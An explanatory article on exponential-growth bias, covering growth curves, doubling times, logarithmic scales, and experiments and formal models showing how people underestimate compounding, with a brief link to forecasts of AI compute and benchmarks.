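# Why people misjudge exponential growth in complex technical systems, and what that does to forecasts of AI

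## What is exponential growth, and how does it differ from other kinds of growth?

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant factor in each equal period, whether it doubles every year or rises by 2% every year. Each increase is a fixed share of the current amount, so the increases themselves keep getting larger. Money at compound interest, bacteria in a fresh culture and an epidemic in its first weeks all grow this way. People who estimate such growth without calculating it usually guess too low, a tendency psychologists call exponential-growth bias. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a measured trend, so their results depend heavily on which type of growth the forecaster assumes.

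### Four types of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Its formula is y = a + dt, where a is the starting value, d the amount added per period and t the number of periods. Much of daily life works like this. *Exponentially counterintuitive*, by the epidemiologist Kucharski, gives the example of a bath, where a tap that runs for twice as long uses twice as much water.

A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. The formula is y = cx^p, where c and the exponent p are constant. The area of a square follows a power law with p = 2, since doubling the side quadruples the area. If p is below 1, returns diminish. With p = 0.5, for example, the input has to quadruple for the output to double. The input can be time, but it is often something else, such as size or cost.

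In exponential growth, the variable t is in the exponent: y = a(1 + r)^t, where r is the growth rate per period (0.09 for 9%) and 1 + r is the growth factor. Textbooks often write the same curve as y = ae^(kt), where e is about 2.718 and k is ln(1 + r), the natural logarithm of the growth factor.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. One common formula is y = c / (1 + Ae^(−bt)), where c is the ceiling, b sets the speed, and A sets the starting value, c / (1 + A).

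The table below gives one example of each. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100 and almost doubles in each of the first few periods.

| Period t | Linear: 1 + t | Power law: t^2 | Exponential: 2^t | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 36 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 64 | 256 | 72.1 |
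| 10 | 11 | 100 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

After one period, the linear, exponential and logistic columns are all at 2. The power law is ahead of the exponential at period 3, and the exponential is permanently ahead only after period 4. The early part of a series is therefore a poor guide to its type of growth, but it is usually what a forecaster has.

The similarity between exponential growth and the start of logistic growth causes the most trouble. *Exponential and Logarithmic Models*, a section of OpenStax's precalculus textbook, works through an influenza outbreak in a community of 1,000 people, with one case on day 0 and a growth rate of b = 0.603. The logistic curve gives 20 cases on day 5 and 294 on day 10. A pure exponential with the same growth rate also gives 20 on day 5, but it gives 416 on day 10 and about 8,500 on day 15, far more than the community's population. Someone counting cases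 during the first five days could not have told the two curves apart. The logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, which is 500 cases in this example and falls between days 11 and 12. After that, each day adds fewer cases than the day before.

Power laws and exponentials can also occur in the same system. Suppose an output rises with the square root of an input, and the input doubles every six months. The output then doubles every twelve months, so it follows a power law in the input and grows exponentially in time. A claim that something "grows exponentially" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker names the variable on the horizontal axis.

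### Doubling time

The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. To find it, set the quantity after T periods equal to twice its starting value:

a(1 + r)^T = 2a

Dividing by a removes the starting value, which is why the doubling time is the same for a small quantity as for a large one:

(1 + r)^T = 2

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives T × ln(1 + r) = ln 2, and so:

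**T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)**

A quantity that grows 26% a day doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.26 = 0.693 / 0.231, or 3.0 days. At 9% a day, it doubles in 0.693 / 0.0862, or 8.0 days. The economists Schonger and Sele (2020) used these growth rates and doubling times in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* to describe a hypothetical epidemic that starts from 974 cases. After 30 days, there are 999,253 cases at 26% a day and 997,376 with a doubling every three days. The small difference comes from rounding the doubling time.

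Doubling time is easy to estimate mentally when the growth rate r is small. In that case ln(1 + r) is close to r, so the doubling time is about 69.3 divided by the growth rate in per cent. Rounding 69.3 to 70 gives the rule of 70, by which a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. Many people prefer 72, which has more divisors and is more accurate at rates around 8%. At 9%, the rule of 72 gives 8.0 periods and the rule of 70 gives 7.8, compared with an exact value of 8.04. At high rates, both rules underestimate the doubling time. At 26% they give 2.8 and 2.7 periods instead of 3.0, and at 100% they give about 0.7 instead of 1.

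Rearranging the formula gives the growth rate r from the doubling time T, as r = 2^(1/T) − 1. A quantity that doubles every four months grows by about 19% a month, or by a factor of eight a year.

Counting doublings makes it easier to see when a linear guess is good enough. In a later article on the same experiment, *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) give the formula used by someone who believes growth is linear, a(1 + rt), which adds the first period's increase again every period. For the 974 cases growing at 9% a day, it gives about 3,600 after 30 days, while the true figure is 12,923, or 3.6 times as many. At 26% a day, it gives about 8,600, while the true figure is nearly a million, or 117 times as many. In those 30 days, the slower epidemic doubles fewer than four times and the faster one doubles ten times.

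Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, which Kucharski recommends remembering as "about 1,000 times". King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, imagine a single drop of water in an empty Olympic swimming pool, with the number of drops doubling every ten seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes, or 36 doublings, but it is only about 1.5% full at five minutes and about half full ten seconds before the end. Kucharski calculates that filling Wembley Stadium in the same way would take 46 doublings, only ten more, although it holds more than a thousand times as much water as the pool.

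### Ordinary and logarithmic scales

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every four months will double six times in two years, reaching 2^6 = 64. A forecaster who sees only the first step, from 1 to 2, and projects it linearly will add 1 every four months and predict 7. After four years, the quantity will be 4,096, while the linear forecast will be 13.

The next table shows the series over two years. Its last two columns give each point's height on a chart 60 millimetres tall, first with an ordinary axis from 0 to 64, then with a logarithmic axis from 1 to 64.

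| Month | Doubling series | Linear projection | Height of the doubling series, ordinary axis | Height of the doubling series, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 mm | 0 mm |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 mm | 20 mm |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 7.5 mm | 30 mm |
| 16 | 16 | 5 | 15 mm | 40 mm |
| 20 | 32 | 6 | 30 mm | 50 mm |
| 24 | 64 | 7 | 60 mm | 60 mm |

On the ordinary axis, the points stay near the bottom for the first year and gain half their final height in the last four months. The growth rate was the same throughout, but a viewer may well conclude that something happened around month 16. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors, each doubling takes up the same 10 millimetres and the points form a straight line. The linear projection becomes less steep on the same scale and ends at 28 millimetres.

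The slope of a line on a logarithmic scale is the growth rate, so parallel lines have the same doubling time however far apart they are. A curve that bends upwards is growing faster than exponentially, and one that flattens is growing more slowly than exponentially. The doubling time is how long the line takes to rise by a factor of two. If the axis has marks only at 1, 10, 100 and so on, the doubling time can be found by dividing the time for a tenfold rise by 3.3.

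Such a chart also has drawbacks. It cannot show zero, and it makes large absolute differences look small. In the example, the top 10 millimetres represent 32 units, while the bottom 10 represent one.

### Testing data for exponential growth

The simplest test for exponential growth is to divide each value by the one before it. If the measurements are equally spaced and the growth is exponential, the ratios are all about the same. Rising differences between values are not enough to show exponential growth, because quadratic growth has them too. University of Alaska Anchorage's *Exponential Relations*, a chapter of a mathematics textbook, compares a quadratic series (0, 2, 8, 18, 32, 50) with an exponential one (3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96). The differences grow in both, but the quadratic ratios fall from 4 to 2.25, 1.78 and 1.56, and approach 1 as the series continues, while every exponential ratio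 is 2.

The other test is to plot the logarithm of each value against time. Exponential growth gives a straight line, and if the data are noisy, regression can fit the line. With natural logarithms, the slope is k and the doubling time is ln 2 / k. One OpenStax exercise has nine values that begin 3.297, 5.437, 8.963 and 14.778. Each is about 1.65 times the one before, so the slope of the logarithms is 0.5 and the doubling time is about 1.4 periods.

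Neither test works on two measurements, because a straight line and an exponential curve both pass exactly through any two rising positive points. The science writer Clegg (2023) raised this objection to a claim that the number of Green councillors was growing exponentially. A third point can separate the two curves if the data are exact, but real data contain errors, which compound along with the quantity. King and colleagues warn that small uncertainties early in an epidemic grow as it progresses, which makes accurate forecasts hard. In the worked example, a forecaster who put the doubling time at five months instead of four would predict 28 after two years, less than half the true 64.

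Even a close fit is evidence only about the period the data cover. The influenza counts up to day 5, for example, would have passed both tests. OpenStax distinguishes interpolation, which estimates values within the range of the observations, from extrapolation, which estimates values beyond it, and asks students to consider whether the model still makes sense beyond that range. This doubt is serious for exponential models because real growth eventually meets a limit.

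### "Exponential" as a word for "fast"

In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "very fast" or "a lot". Merriam-Webster's dictionary records this sense, "an extremely rapid increase", alongside the mathematical one. Merriam-Webster's *Can 'Exponential' Mean 'Lots'?* defends that decision by arguing that lexicographers describe how people use words. Merriam-Webster also expects the mathematical sense to survive, as the mathematical senses of "angle" and "multiply" have.

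Using "exponential" to mean "fast" may be correct in English, but in a forecast the two senses give different numbers. Compare a fund of 1,000 that grows by 500 a year with another fund of 1,000 that grows by 10% a year. In the first year the linear fund gains five times as much, and most people would call it the fast one. It stays ahead for 28 years, but after 50 years it holds 26,000 and the exponential fund about 117,000. Someone who takes "exponential" to mean "fast" will apply the word to the linear fund, and may then forecast compounding for that fund and overlook it in the other. As King and colleagues put it, exponential growth need not be fast. Its defining feature is a fixed doubling time, which can be ten seconds or 35 years.

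### From growth curves to forecasts of AI

Only some quantities in AI can compound for a long time. Training compute is the total calculation used to fit an AI model to its data, usually counted in arithmetic operations. It has no fixed maximum, although money, chips and electricity limit it in practice. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. If the score is the percentage of correct answers, it is bounded, meaning that it has a fixed maximum, so a system that scores 60% cannot double its score. Some forecasts of these quantities come from AI specialists and some from superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their unusually accurate record on short-term questions.

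Any of these people can misjudge growth over time, either by treating a quantity that compounds as if it grew by equal amounts or by extending an exponential past the point where growth slows. They can also misjudge the effect of scale. A person may understand how one transistor works (it is a tiny electronic switch) and still have no feel for what billions of them do together. People can make this error even when the number of parts isn't growing. A forecast can contain both errors when the number of parts is growing exponentially.

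## How badly do people underestimate exponential growth in experiments?

In the best-known experiment, from the 1975 paper *Misperception of exponential growth*, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be in the tenth year. The values were e^1 to e^5, rounded, so the index grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year and would reach e^10, or about 22,000, in the tenth. Ninety per cent of the subjects gave less than half of that, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

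The index doubles just over seven times between the fifth year and the tenth. The task was hard because subjects had to name a figure almost 150 times as large as any number in the question. Wagenaar and a colleague, Timmers, spent the next few years changing the task to see what would make the answers more accurate.

### Other versions of the task

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, tested whether five numbers were too few to extrapolate from. They showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same rise from 3 to 148 as three numbers (3, 20, 148), the original five, or seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). They also used steeper series, and allowed 20 seconds for each problem.

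Two theories made opposite predictions about the effect of showing people more numbers. The psychologist Gregory Jones had suggested in 1977 that people continue a series with a polynomial, a sum of powers of t such as 2t^2 + 3t + 1. A polynomial through seven of these points climbs faster than one through three, so people shown more numbers should have given higher answers. Wagenaar and Timmers thought people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers. Those gaps shrink when the numbers are closer together, so more numbers should have led to lower answers.

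Students who saw seven numbers gave estimates about a third as large as those of students who saw three. But the students who saw three were no better at judging the rate of growth. Within each group, students multiplied the last number they saw by about the same factor whether the series was steep or shallow. Those who saw three numbers used a larger factor, apparently because they had a general feeling that the result would be big.

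*The pond-and-duckweed problem* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1979) reported three further experiments, which presented growth without numbers. People still underestimated it, and more frequent observations again made their estimates worse. A reluctance to write down large numbers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Inverting the series did help. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, point out that many growing quantities have a shrinking counterpart, such as the number of square miles per person when a population rises. They gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, for which the tenth value is 3. Some students had to predict the tenth value, and others had to say when the series would reach a given level.

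Among the students who predicted values, the best quarter matched the exponential. In Timmers and Wagenaar's fitted model, the middle students responded to between 54% and 65% of the exponent, compared with about 20% for most people who see a rising series. The weakest quarter hardly improved. Students who had to name a year did better still. The right answer was always 1980, and three-quarters of them answered 1982 or earlier.

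Timmers and Wagenaar found a smaller effect with graphs. They showed 27 students 72 pairs of curves, each with one curve steep at the start and one steep at the end, and asked which would reach the edge of the graph first. Both curves in a pair reached it at the same point, but the students chose the curve steep at the start in 67% of their judgements. The preference was strong for sharply bent curves and disappeared for the least bent.

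A falling series is easier to predict partly because the possible error is smaller. Most of the change has already happened, and the answer has to lie between zero and the last number, whereas a rising series has no upper limit. The falling series are also evidence against the simplest explanation of the bias, that people just extend a straight line. The last two numbers in the example are 1,097 and 403, so a straight line would reach −291 a year later.

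### Five numbers have no single correct continuation

By January 2022, researchers had cited the 1975 study at least 320 times, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made it more popular than ever. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the study "seriously flawed" and uses it to show how researchers can repeat an error for decades by citing work they have not examined.

One weakness of the experiments by Wagenaar and his colleagues is that they didn't tell participants what rule produced the numbers. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argues that without such a rule, no continuation of a number series is "correct". The instructions in the 1978 experiment, for instance, asked students to assume only that the process "goes on uninhibited". That excludes a ceiling, but it doesn't say that the quantity grows by a constant factor.

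Many rules fit the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. One of them uses repeated subtraction. The differences between neighbouring numbers are 4, 13, 35 and 93. Subtracting again gives 9, 22 and 58, then 13 and 36, and finally 23. Keeping the 23 constant and adding back up gives 358 for the sixth year and 4,353 for the tenth. This rule is a quartic, a polynomial whose highest power is t^4, and it fits all five numbers exactly. The exponential e^t matches them only after rounding. The table compares the quartic with some other rules.

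| Rule | Reproduces all five numbers? | Value in the tenth year | Share of e^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the last increase, 93, every year | No | 613 | 3% |
| Best-fitting quadratic | No | 955 | 4% |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 | Yes, after rounding | about 6,960 | 32% |
| Quartic | Yes, exactly | 4,353 | 20% |
| Exponential, e^t | Yes, after rounding | 22,026 | 100% |

The share of subjects who gave less than half of the "right" answer, 90%, is a poor measure of how many people misjudge exponential growth, because it includes people who applied a reasonable rule correctly. Any of the first four rules gives an answer that low, and two of them fit the data perfectly well. A lower figure also agrees with common sense, since few people would expect pollution to rise 150-fold in five years.

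The objection does not justify all of the subjects' answers. Two-thirds of them were below about 2,200, which is half of what the quartic gives and less than a third of the logistic figure. Answers that low are closer to the straight line and the quadratic, neither of which fits the numbers. The best-fitting quadratic is slightly negative in the second year.

Jones believed that people used roughly a quadratic. His evidence included an experiment published in 1983 by the psychologist Gideon Keren, who avoided the ambiguity by stating the rule. Keren told Canadian subjects that an item had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that inflation had been 70% a year and would stay there. He asked for the price 13 years later. The correct answer is $3 × 1.7^13, or $2,971. The median answer was $20.70.

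Jones calculated that a quadratic fitted to the four prices would give $55.40, much closer to the median answer than the exponential is. A straight line that adds the last increase of $1.24 every year for 13 years gives $19.12, which is closer still. Keren replied in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model* (1984) that the existing data could not show which curve people had in mind, and that finding out would take a different kind of experiment. Keren had also tested people in Israel, who had lived through high inflation. Their estimates were higher than the Canadians' but still too low.

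Jones and Keren disagreed about how people arrive at their answers. Keren's experiment is better evidence of the size of the error than the pollution index, because Keren's had a correct answer and the typical subject gave less than a hundredth of it.

### Linear and exponential scatterplots

The experiments with the pollution index and Keren's prices did not include a linear series for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether people had a specific problem with exponential growth or were generally cautious about predicting anything far ahead. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) included that comparison in a study of 521 people.

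Ciccione and colleagues asked people to extend the trends shown in scatterplots. They varied whether the trend was linear or exponential, how much random noise the points had, whether the vertical axis was ordinary or logarithmic, and whether people answered by pointing to a position or giving a number. People extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they consistently underestimated the noisy exponential ones. General caution doesn't explain this difference, because it would have lowered the estimates for both. People also underestimated exponential trends when they answered by pointing, so the error did not depend on having to produce a large number.

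Ciccione and colleagues found that the bias was smaller when they replaced the scattered points with a clean exponential curve. It was also smaller on a logarithmic axis and among people who knew more mathematics. The results fit a model in which an observer usually extends the right curve but sometimes mistakes a noisy exponential for a quadratic.

That partly supports Jones, although he expected people to see quadratics in any accelerating series, while this model only requires that they sometimes do. It is easy to mistake an exponential for a quadratic because the two curves can stay close for several periods, as t^2 and 2^t do, and a little noise in the early points is enough to hide the difference. The mistake leads to large errors once the exponential grows far beyond the quadratic.

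A noisy scatterplot is still somewhat ambiguous, as the five numbers were, because other curves may fit the points about as well. People in this experiment had to recognise exponential growth before they could project it, and some of their error came from failing to recognise it. Forecasters working with real measurements also have to do both. To measure errors in projection alone, an experimenter has to tell people the growth rate.

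### Savings, debt and economic growth

Questions about money usually state the rate. In *Underestimation of money growth and pensions*, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019) asked 77 members of the public in Dublin what €1,000 invested at 5% a year would be worth after five years. The median answer was €1,250, which is what people get by adding €50 a year. The correct answer is €1,276, so the median was only 2% too low.

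After 20 years the correct figure is €2,653, and the median answer was 84% of it, or about €2,230. McGowan and colleagues attribute this underestimate to linear calculation too, but adding €50 a year for 20 years gives €2,000, or 75%. That was the lower-quartile answer, so the median respondent had made some allowance for compounding. Some people allowed far too much, and nine gave more than double the correct amount.

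The same people did much worse when the saver paid in €1,000 every year. The fund reaches €34,719 after 20 years and €126,840 after 40, but the median answers were 60% and 34% of those amounts, or about €20,800 and €43,100. The deposits alone come to €20,000 and €40,000, so the median answers included almost no interest. Undergraduates in a 2011 study by McKenzie and Liersch made nearly the same error, estimating about a third of the correct amount after 40 years at 5% interest.

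McGowan and colleagues found only mixed evidence that regular saving makes exponential-growth bias worse. In their next experiment, 96 Dublin consumers compared two people who began saving for retirement at different ages. One group said how much the later saver would need to pay in to catch up, and chose too small an amount in 74% of the questions about regular saving and 67% of those about lump sums. The other group said how late the second person could start, and underestimated growth less often, in 59% of the questions about regular saving and 55% of those about lump sums.

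If regular saving strengthened the bias, the difference between regular saving and lump sums should have been larger at 7% interest than at 3%. In the group that chose amounts, it was larger at 7%, but in the group that chose ages, it was smaller. In both groups, the difference depended on the number of years left until retirement, as McGowan and colleagues would expect if people add up the deposits incorrectly. If that is right, a good part of the pension error is poor addition, and the 34% figure overstates how badly people misjudge compounding, which the lump-sum questions test better.

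The evidence on debt comes mostly from surveys. The economists Stango and Zinman, whose 2009 work brought the term "exponential-growth bias" into household finance, found that people who underestimated compound interest borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter loans and investments. In 2016 Levy and Tasoff estimated that someone without the bias would build up 55% to 90% more wealth than someone who ignored compounding altogether.

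These are correlations, and people who misjudge interest may also differ from others in ways that affect their finances, such as caring less about the future. Goda and colleagues examined this in 2015 and found only a weak relationship between the bias and a preference for having money sooner. Other explanations, such as income or schooling, are harder to rule out. The surveys make it plausible that the bias costs people money, but they do not show how much of the difference in wealth it causes.

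*How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments with experts and laypeople. Both groups clearly underestimated growth when the rate was above 1%, though the experts' errors were smaller. Presenting the task as a financial investment improved the estimates slightly, but incentives did not affect accuracy. McGowan and colleagues also rewarded accurate answers, with extra entries in a prize draw, and most answers were still too low. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain the underestimates.

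A reader's comment on the blog Econlib (2009) quotes one of the questions, which asked how much national income would rise in 25 years if the economy grew by 5% a year. The correct answer is 238.64%, while adding five percentage points a year gives 125%. At 1% a year, income rises 28% with compounding and 25% without it. Someone who ignores compounding is nearly right at rates that low, so it is not surprising that the bias showed up only at higher rates.

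### Numeracy and expertise

Researchers disagree about whether mathematical skill protects people from underestimating exponential growth. The University of Salzburg's announcement of a pandemic study, *Covid-19: How to clearly communicate the significance of exponential growth*, quotes its first author, Florian Hutzler, as saying that the bias "is unrelated to an individual's mathematical aptitude or experience". Ciccione and colleagues found that mathematical knowledge reduced the bias. Christandl and Fetchenhauer found that experts did better than laypeople but still underestimated the growth.

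Experts did best in a study by McGowan and colleagues, which put two questions to 39 people at a conference on economics and psychology, nearly all academic researchers. The participants had 30 seconds and no calculator. For €1,000 invested at 5% for 30 years, their median answer was €4,500 (the correct answer is €4,322). For €1,000 paid in every year, it was €75,000 (the correct answer is €69,761). As a group, they showed no detectable bias towards low answers.

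Many of the researchers' individual answers were far from correct. On the first question, a quarter of the answers were below 58% of the correct amount, and another quarter were nearly four times the correct amount or higher. The researchers knew they had to allow for compounding but could not tell by how much. Their overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the median, so asking only one of them would have been much riskier than asking all 39.

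Experts may also be calculating instead of relying on intuition. In 2007 Eisenstein and Hoch reported that people with expertise often used the rule of 72. At 5%, the rule gives a doubling time of 14.4 years, so €1,000 doubles slightly more than twice in 30 years, to just over €4,000. Anyone who knows the rule can work that out in 30 seconds. If the academics used it, their intuition about growth may have been no better than anyone else's.

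General education seems to offer less protection. In McGowan and colleagues' experiment on starting ages and amounts, people with degrees were less likely to underestimate when choosing an age, but not when choosing an amount. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites two studies in which people with an advanced education in mathematics showed the bias. It is a protocol for a systematic review, so it describes planned methods and gives no pooled estimate of the effect's size. In 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers found that students who had learned about the misperception still underestimated steep growth.

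An idea from Timmers and Wagenaar may explain why only some studies find an effect of skill. Good and bad subjects responded almost equally little to the growth rate when a series rose, but differed widely when it fell. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested that the rising series had been too hard for everyone. They wrote that asking people to lift 1,000 kilograms can't show who is stronger, though a 100-kilogram weight might. Numeracy could likewise make a visible difference on easier tasks, such as savings at 5% or a clean graph, and almost none for an epidemic that doubles every three days. This remains a conjecture because no experiment described here gave the same people both kinds of task with a stated growth rate.

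### The error grows with the number of doublings

In experiments where people knew the growth rate, their errors ranged from 2% to more than 99%. The table below combines the lump-sum answers that McGowan and colleagues collected, Keren's inflation question from 1983, and the two epidemics described by Schonger and Sele, who told one group of subjects the daily growth rate. The linear answer is calculated without compounding.

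| Question | Doublings | Correct answer | Linear answer | Median answer | Median as share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 at 5% a year, 5 years | 0.4 | €1,276 | €1,250 | €1,250 | 98% |
| €1,000 at 5% a year, 20 years | 1.4 | €2,653 | €2,000 | about €2,230 | 84% |
| 974 cases at 9% a day, 30 days | 3.7 | 12,923 | about 3,600 | 5,000 | 39% |
| $3 at 70% a year, 13 years | 10 | $2,971 | $30.30 | $20.70 | 0.7% |
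| 974 cases at 26% a day, 30 days | 10 | 999,253 | about 8,600 | 15,000 | 1.5% |

The median answer is within a factor of two of the linear answer in every row. The correct answer gets further from both as the number of doublings increases, until the median answer is wrong by a factor of about 70 in one case and more than 140 in the other. The rows come from different people answering different questions in different decades, so the table can't show exactly how the error increases. But it does show why a single figure for the bias, such as the 90% from 1975, means little unless the number of doublings is also given.

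The bias also becomes more common as growth gets faster. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, among people who knew the growth rate, 65% showed the bias when growth was 9% a day and 90% did when it was 26% a day. With slow growth, the direction of the error is much less predictable. When McGowan and colleagues asked about the €1,000 left for 20 years, a quarter of their subjects overestimated the result by at least 18%.

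## Why does intuition treat exponential growth as nearly linear?

People's answers stay close to the linear answer even when the correct one is a hundred times higher. This could happen because they misjudge how fast a quantity is growing, or because they know the rate exactly but fail to compound it. Researchers have a formal model of each mistake, and the two models give different predictions for some simple cases.

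### Two formal models

Wagenaar and his colleagues proposed that people use the right kind of curve with too small an exponent. If a quantity grows as e^(bx), where x is time, the growth that people perceive is

**αe^(βbx)**

Here β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. An unbiased person has α = β = 1. Wagenaar and Timmers report that in the early experiments α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2. With graphs, β was about 0.04.

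The pollution index from the 1975 experiment had reached 148, with b = 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, a person expects the index to grow by a factor of e^(0.2 × 5), or 2.7, over the next five years, and predicts about 400. A straight line gives 613, so a curve with a shrunken exponent can end up below a linear forecast, and we can't tell from a single low prediction whether someone had in mind a line or a curve that grows too slowly.

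The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, modelled the other mistake. The person in their model knows the interest rate but compounds only a fraction α of the interest (this α has nothing to do with Wagenaar's). The rest of the interest piles up without earning anything, like cash under a mattress. If the rate is r, the person believes that one dollar will be worth this much after t periods:

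**(1 + αr)^t + (1 − α)rt**

With α = 1 the formula gives the correct value, and with α = 0 it gives simple interest, 1 + rt, which is a straight line. Suppose $100 earns 10% for 20 periods and α is 0.5. The first term is 1.05^20, or 2.65, and the second is 0.5 × 0.1 × 20, or 1, so the person expects $365 instead of the correct $673.

| Question | Correct | Shrunken exponent (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Half the interest compounds (α = 0.5) | No compounding (α = 0) |
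|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 gains 10% a period, 20 periods | $673 | $146 | $365 | $300 |
| $100 gains 4%, one period | $104 | $101 | $104 | $104 |
| $100 loses 10% a period, 5 periods | $59 | $90 | $52 | $50 |

The models make different predictions in the last two rows. Levy and Tasoff's model predicts no error after one period, because there is nothing to compound yet. When an asset loses value, people who shrink the exponent expect too much to be left, while people who neglect compounding expect too little.

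Levy and Tasoff tested both cases. About three-quarters of their subjects gave exactly $104 for the one-period question. Twice as many people answered too low as too high on the questions about falling assets. Both results favour partial compounding, at least for people who know the rate. Wagenaar designed his model for a different task, in which subjects were given only a series of numbers, so these results do not refute it for that task.

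The shrunken exponent seems strange when people know the growth rate. Keren applied the model to his inflation question, in which the price of a $3 item rises 70% a year for 13 years. To reproduce the median answer of $20.70, the model needs a starting price of $5.73 and a period of 2.43 years. Jones objected that the subjects knew the real price and number of years and had no reason to replace them.

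Partial compounding doesn't explain that answer either, because even someone who ignored compounding completely would have said $30.30. Keren had shown people the earlier prices as well as the rate, and many may have ignored the rate and extended the prices in a straight line.

No single value of α fits every growth rate. In Schonger and Sele's epidemic experiment, the median forecasts imply an α of about 0.5 when cases grow by 9% a day and about 0.3 when they grow by 26%. Schonger and Sele class both formulas as "as-if" models, which are meant to predict people's answers rather than describe how they think.

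Neither formula easily explains the answers to one of their questions. They asked how many cases a country would avoid over 30 days by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer is about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600. Someone with a fixed idea of the two curves, even a wrong one, should answer with the difference between their own forecasts for the two growth rates. Among people who saw this question first, a regression put the answer at only 37% of that difference. People seem to judge a change in the growth rate even worse than they judge growth itself.

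### How much of the interest people compound

Levy and Tasoff measured α by asking 569 members of a representative panel of US households ten questions. Accurate answers earned up to 80 cents each. The subjects had a week and could use any tool.

The median α was 0.53 and the mean was 0.60. A third of the subjects had an α of zero, meaning that simple interest described their answers best, and only 4% were fully correct. In all, 85% had an α between 0 and 1. An α above 1 means that a person overestimates growth.

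These numbers reflect calculation as well as intuition. The 6% of subjects who reported using an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, so some of the people near 1 had probably looked up the answer. The measure is fairly stable at the bottom of the range. Of the 126 control-group subjects with an α of zero on the first ten questions, 62% had zero again on a second set. People who got the one-period question wrong had much the same α as those who got it right, so the low values aren't explained by people not knowing what an interest rate is. Education made no difference to α either.

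Neglecting a little of the compounding causes little error over short horizons. At 5% growth for 20 periods, someone with an α of 0.9 underestimates the final value by 5%, compared with 25% for someone with an α of zero. But the person with an α of 0.9 will underestimate a debt growing at 1% a day by about 30% after a year. Over many periods, the perceived value still grows exponentially, but at the rate αr instead of r, and the effect of that difference compounds too.

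The size of the error also depends on whether the rate is stated per day or per year. At 1% a day, a debt grows nearly 38-fold in a year, but someone who ignores compounding expects it to grow less than fivefold. If the lender stated the yearly figure, the borrower wouldn't need to compound the daily rate. Levy and Tasoff point out that the leading British payday lender advertised its loans as "1 percent per day".

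### Four psychological explanations

The formulas don't explain why people compound too little. Four explanations are common, and all of them predict that people's estimates will fall further short as the growth rate rises or the horizon lengthens. Experiments have found this pattern, but it can't help us choose between the explanations because they all predict it, so results from falling series are more useful for that purpose.

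| Explanation | Higher growth rate | Longer horizon | Falling series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of compounding | Larger error | No error for one period, then a growing one | Forecast too low |
| Anchoring on the latest value | Larger error | Error from the first period, then a growing one | Forecast too high |
| Preference for straight lines | Larger error | Growing error | Forecast too low, possibly below zero |
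| Overuse of proportionality | Larger error | Growing error, because twice the time gives twice the increase | Forecast too low, possibly below zero |

One explanation is that people neglect compounding and apply the growth rate to the original amount every time. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, McKenzie and Liersch (2011) found that most of their participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years.

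Better evidence comes from questions where neglecting compounding makes people's answers too high. If an asset gains 60% in odd periods and nothing in even ones, its average rate is 30%, but it grows only as fast as an asset that gains 26.5% every period. Levy and Tasoff included a question about an asset whose rates had a positive average but which ended exactly where it began. Of their subjects, 58% expected a gain, 22% a loss, and 20% correctly expected no change.

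People make the same mistake when growth is random. In *Hidden Skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer, Weizsäcker and colleagues described an asset that is equally likely to gain 70% or lose 60% in each period. One gain and one loss leave 68% of the money, although the percentages add up to a gain of 10%. Subjects greatly overestimated the median outcome, and the results fit a model in which people confuse geometric growth with linear growth.

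People may anchor on the latest value and adjust upwards too little. Tversky and Kahneman reported a similar effect in 1973. People estimated 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 much more accurately than 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 8. The first few steps give a large number in descending order and a small one in ascending order, and the final estimate stays near that number.

The evidence from falling series is mixed. For the series that falls from 22,026 to 403, the values Timmers and Wagenaar fitted to their middle students imply a prediction of about 10, while the exponential gives 3. That prediction is too high, as anchoring would lead us to expect. Levy and Tasoff's subjects, who knew the rate, mostly predicted values that were too low.

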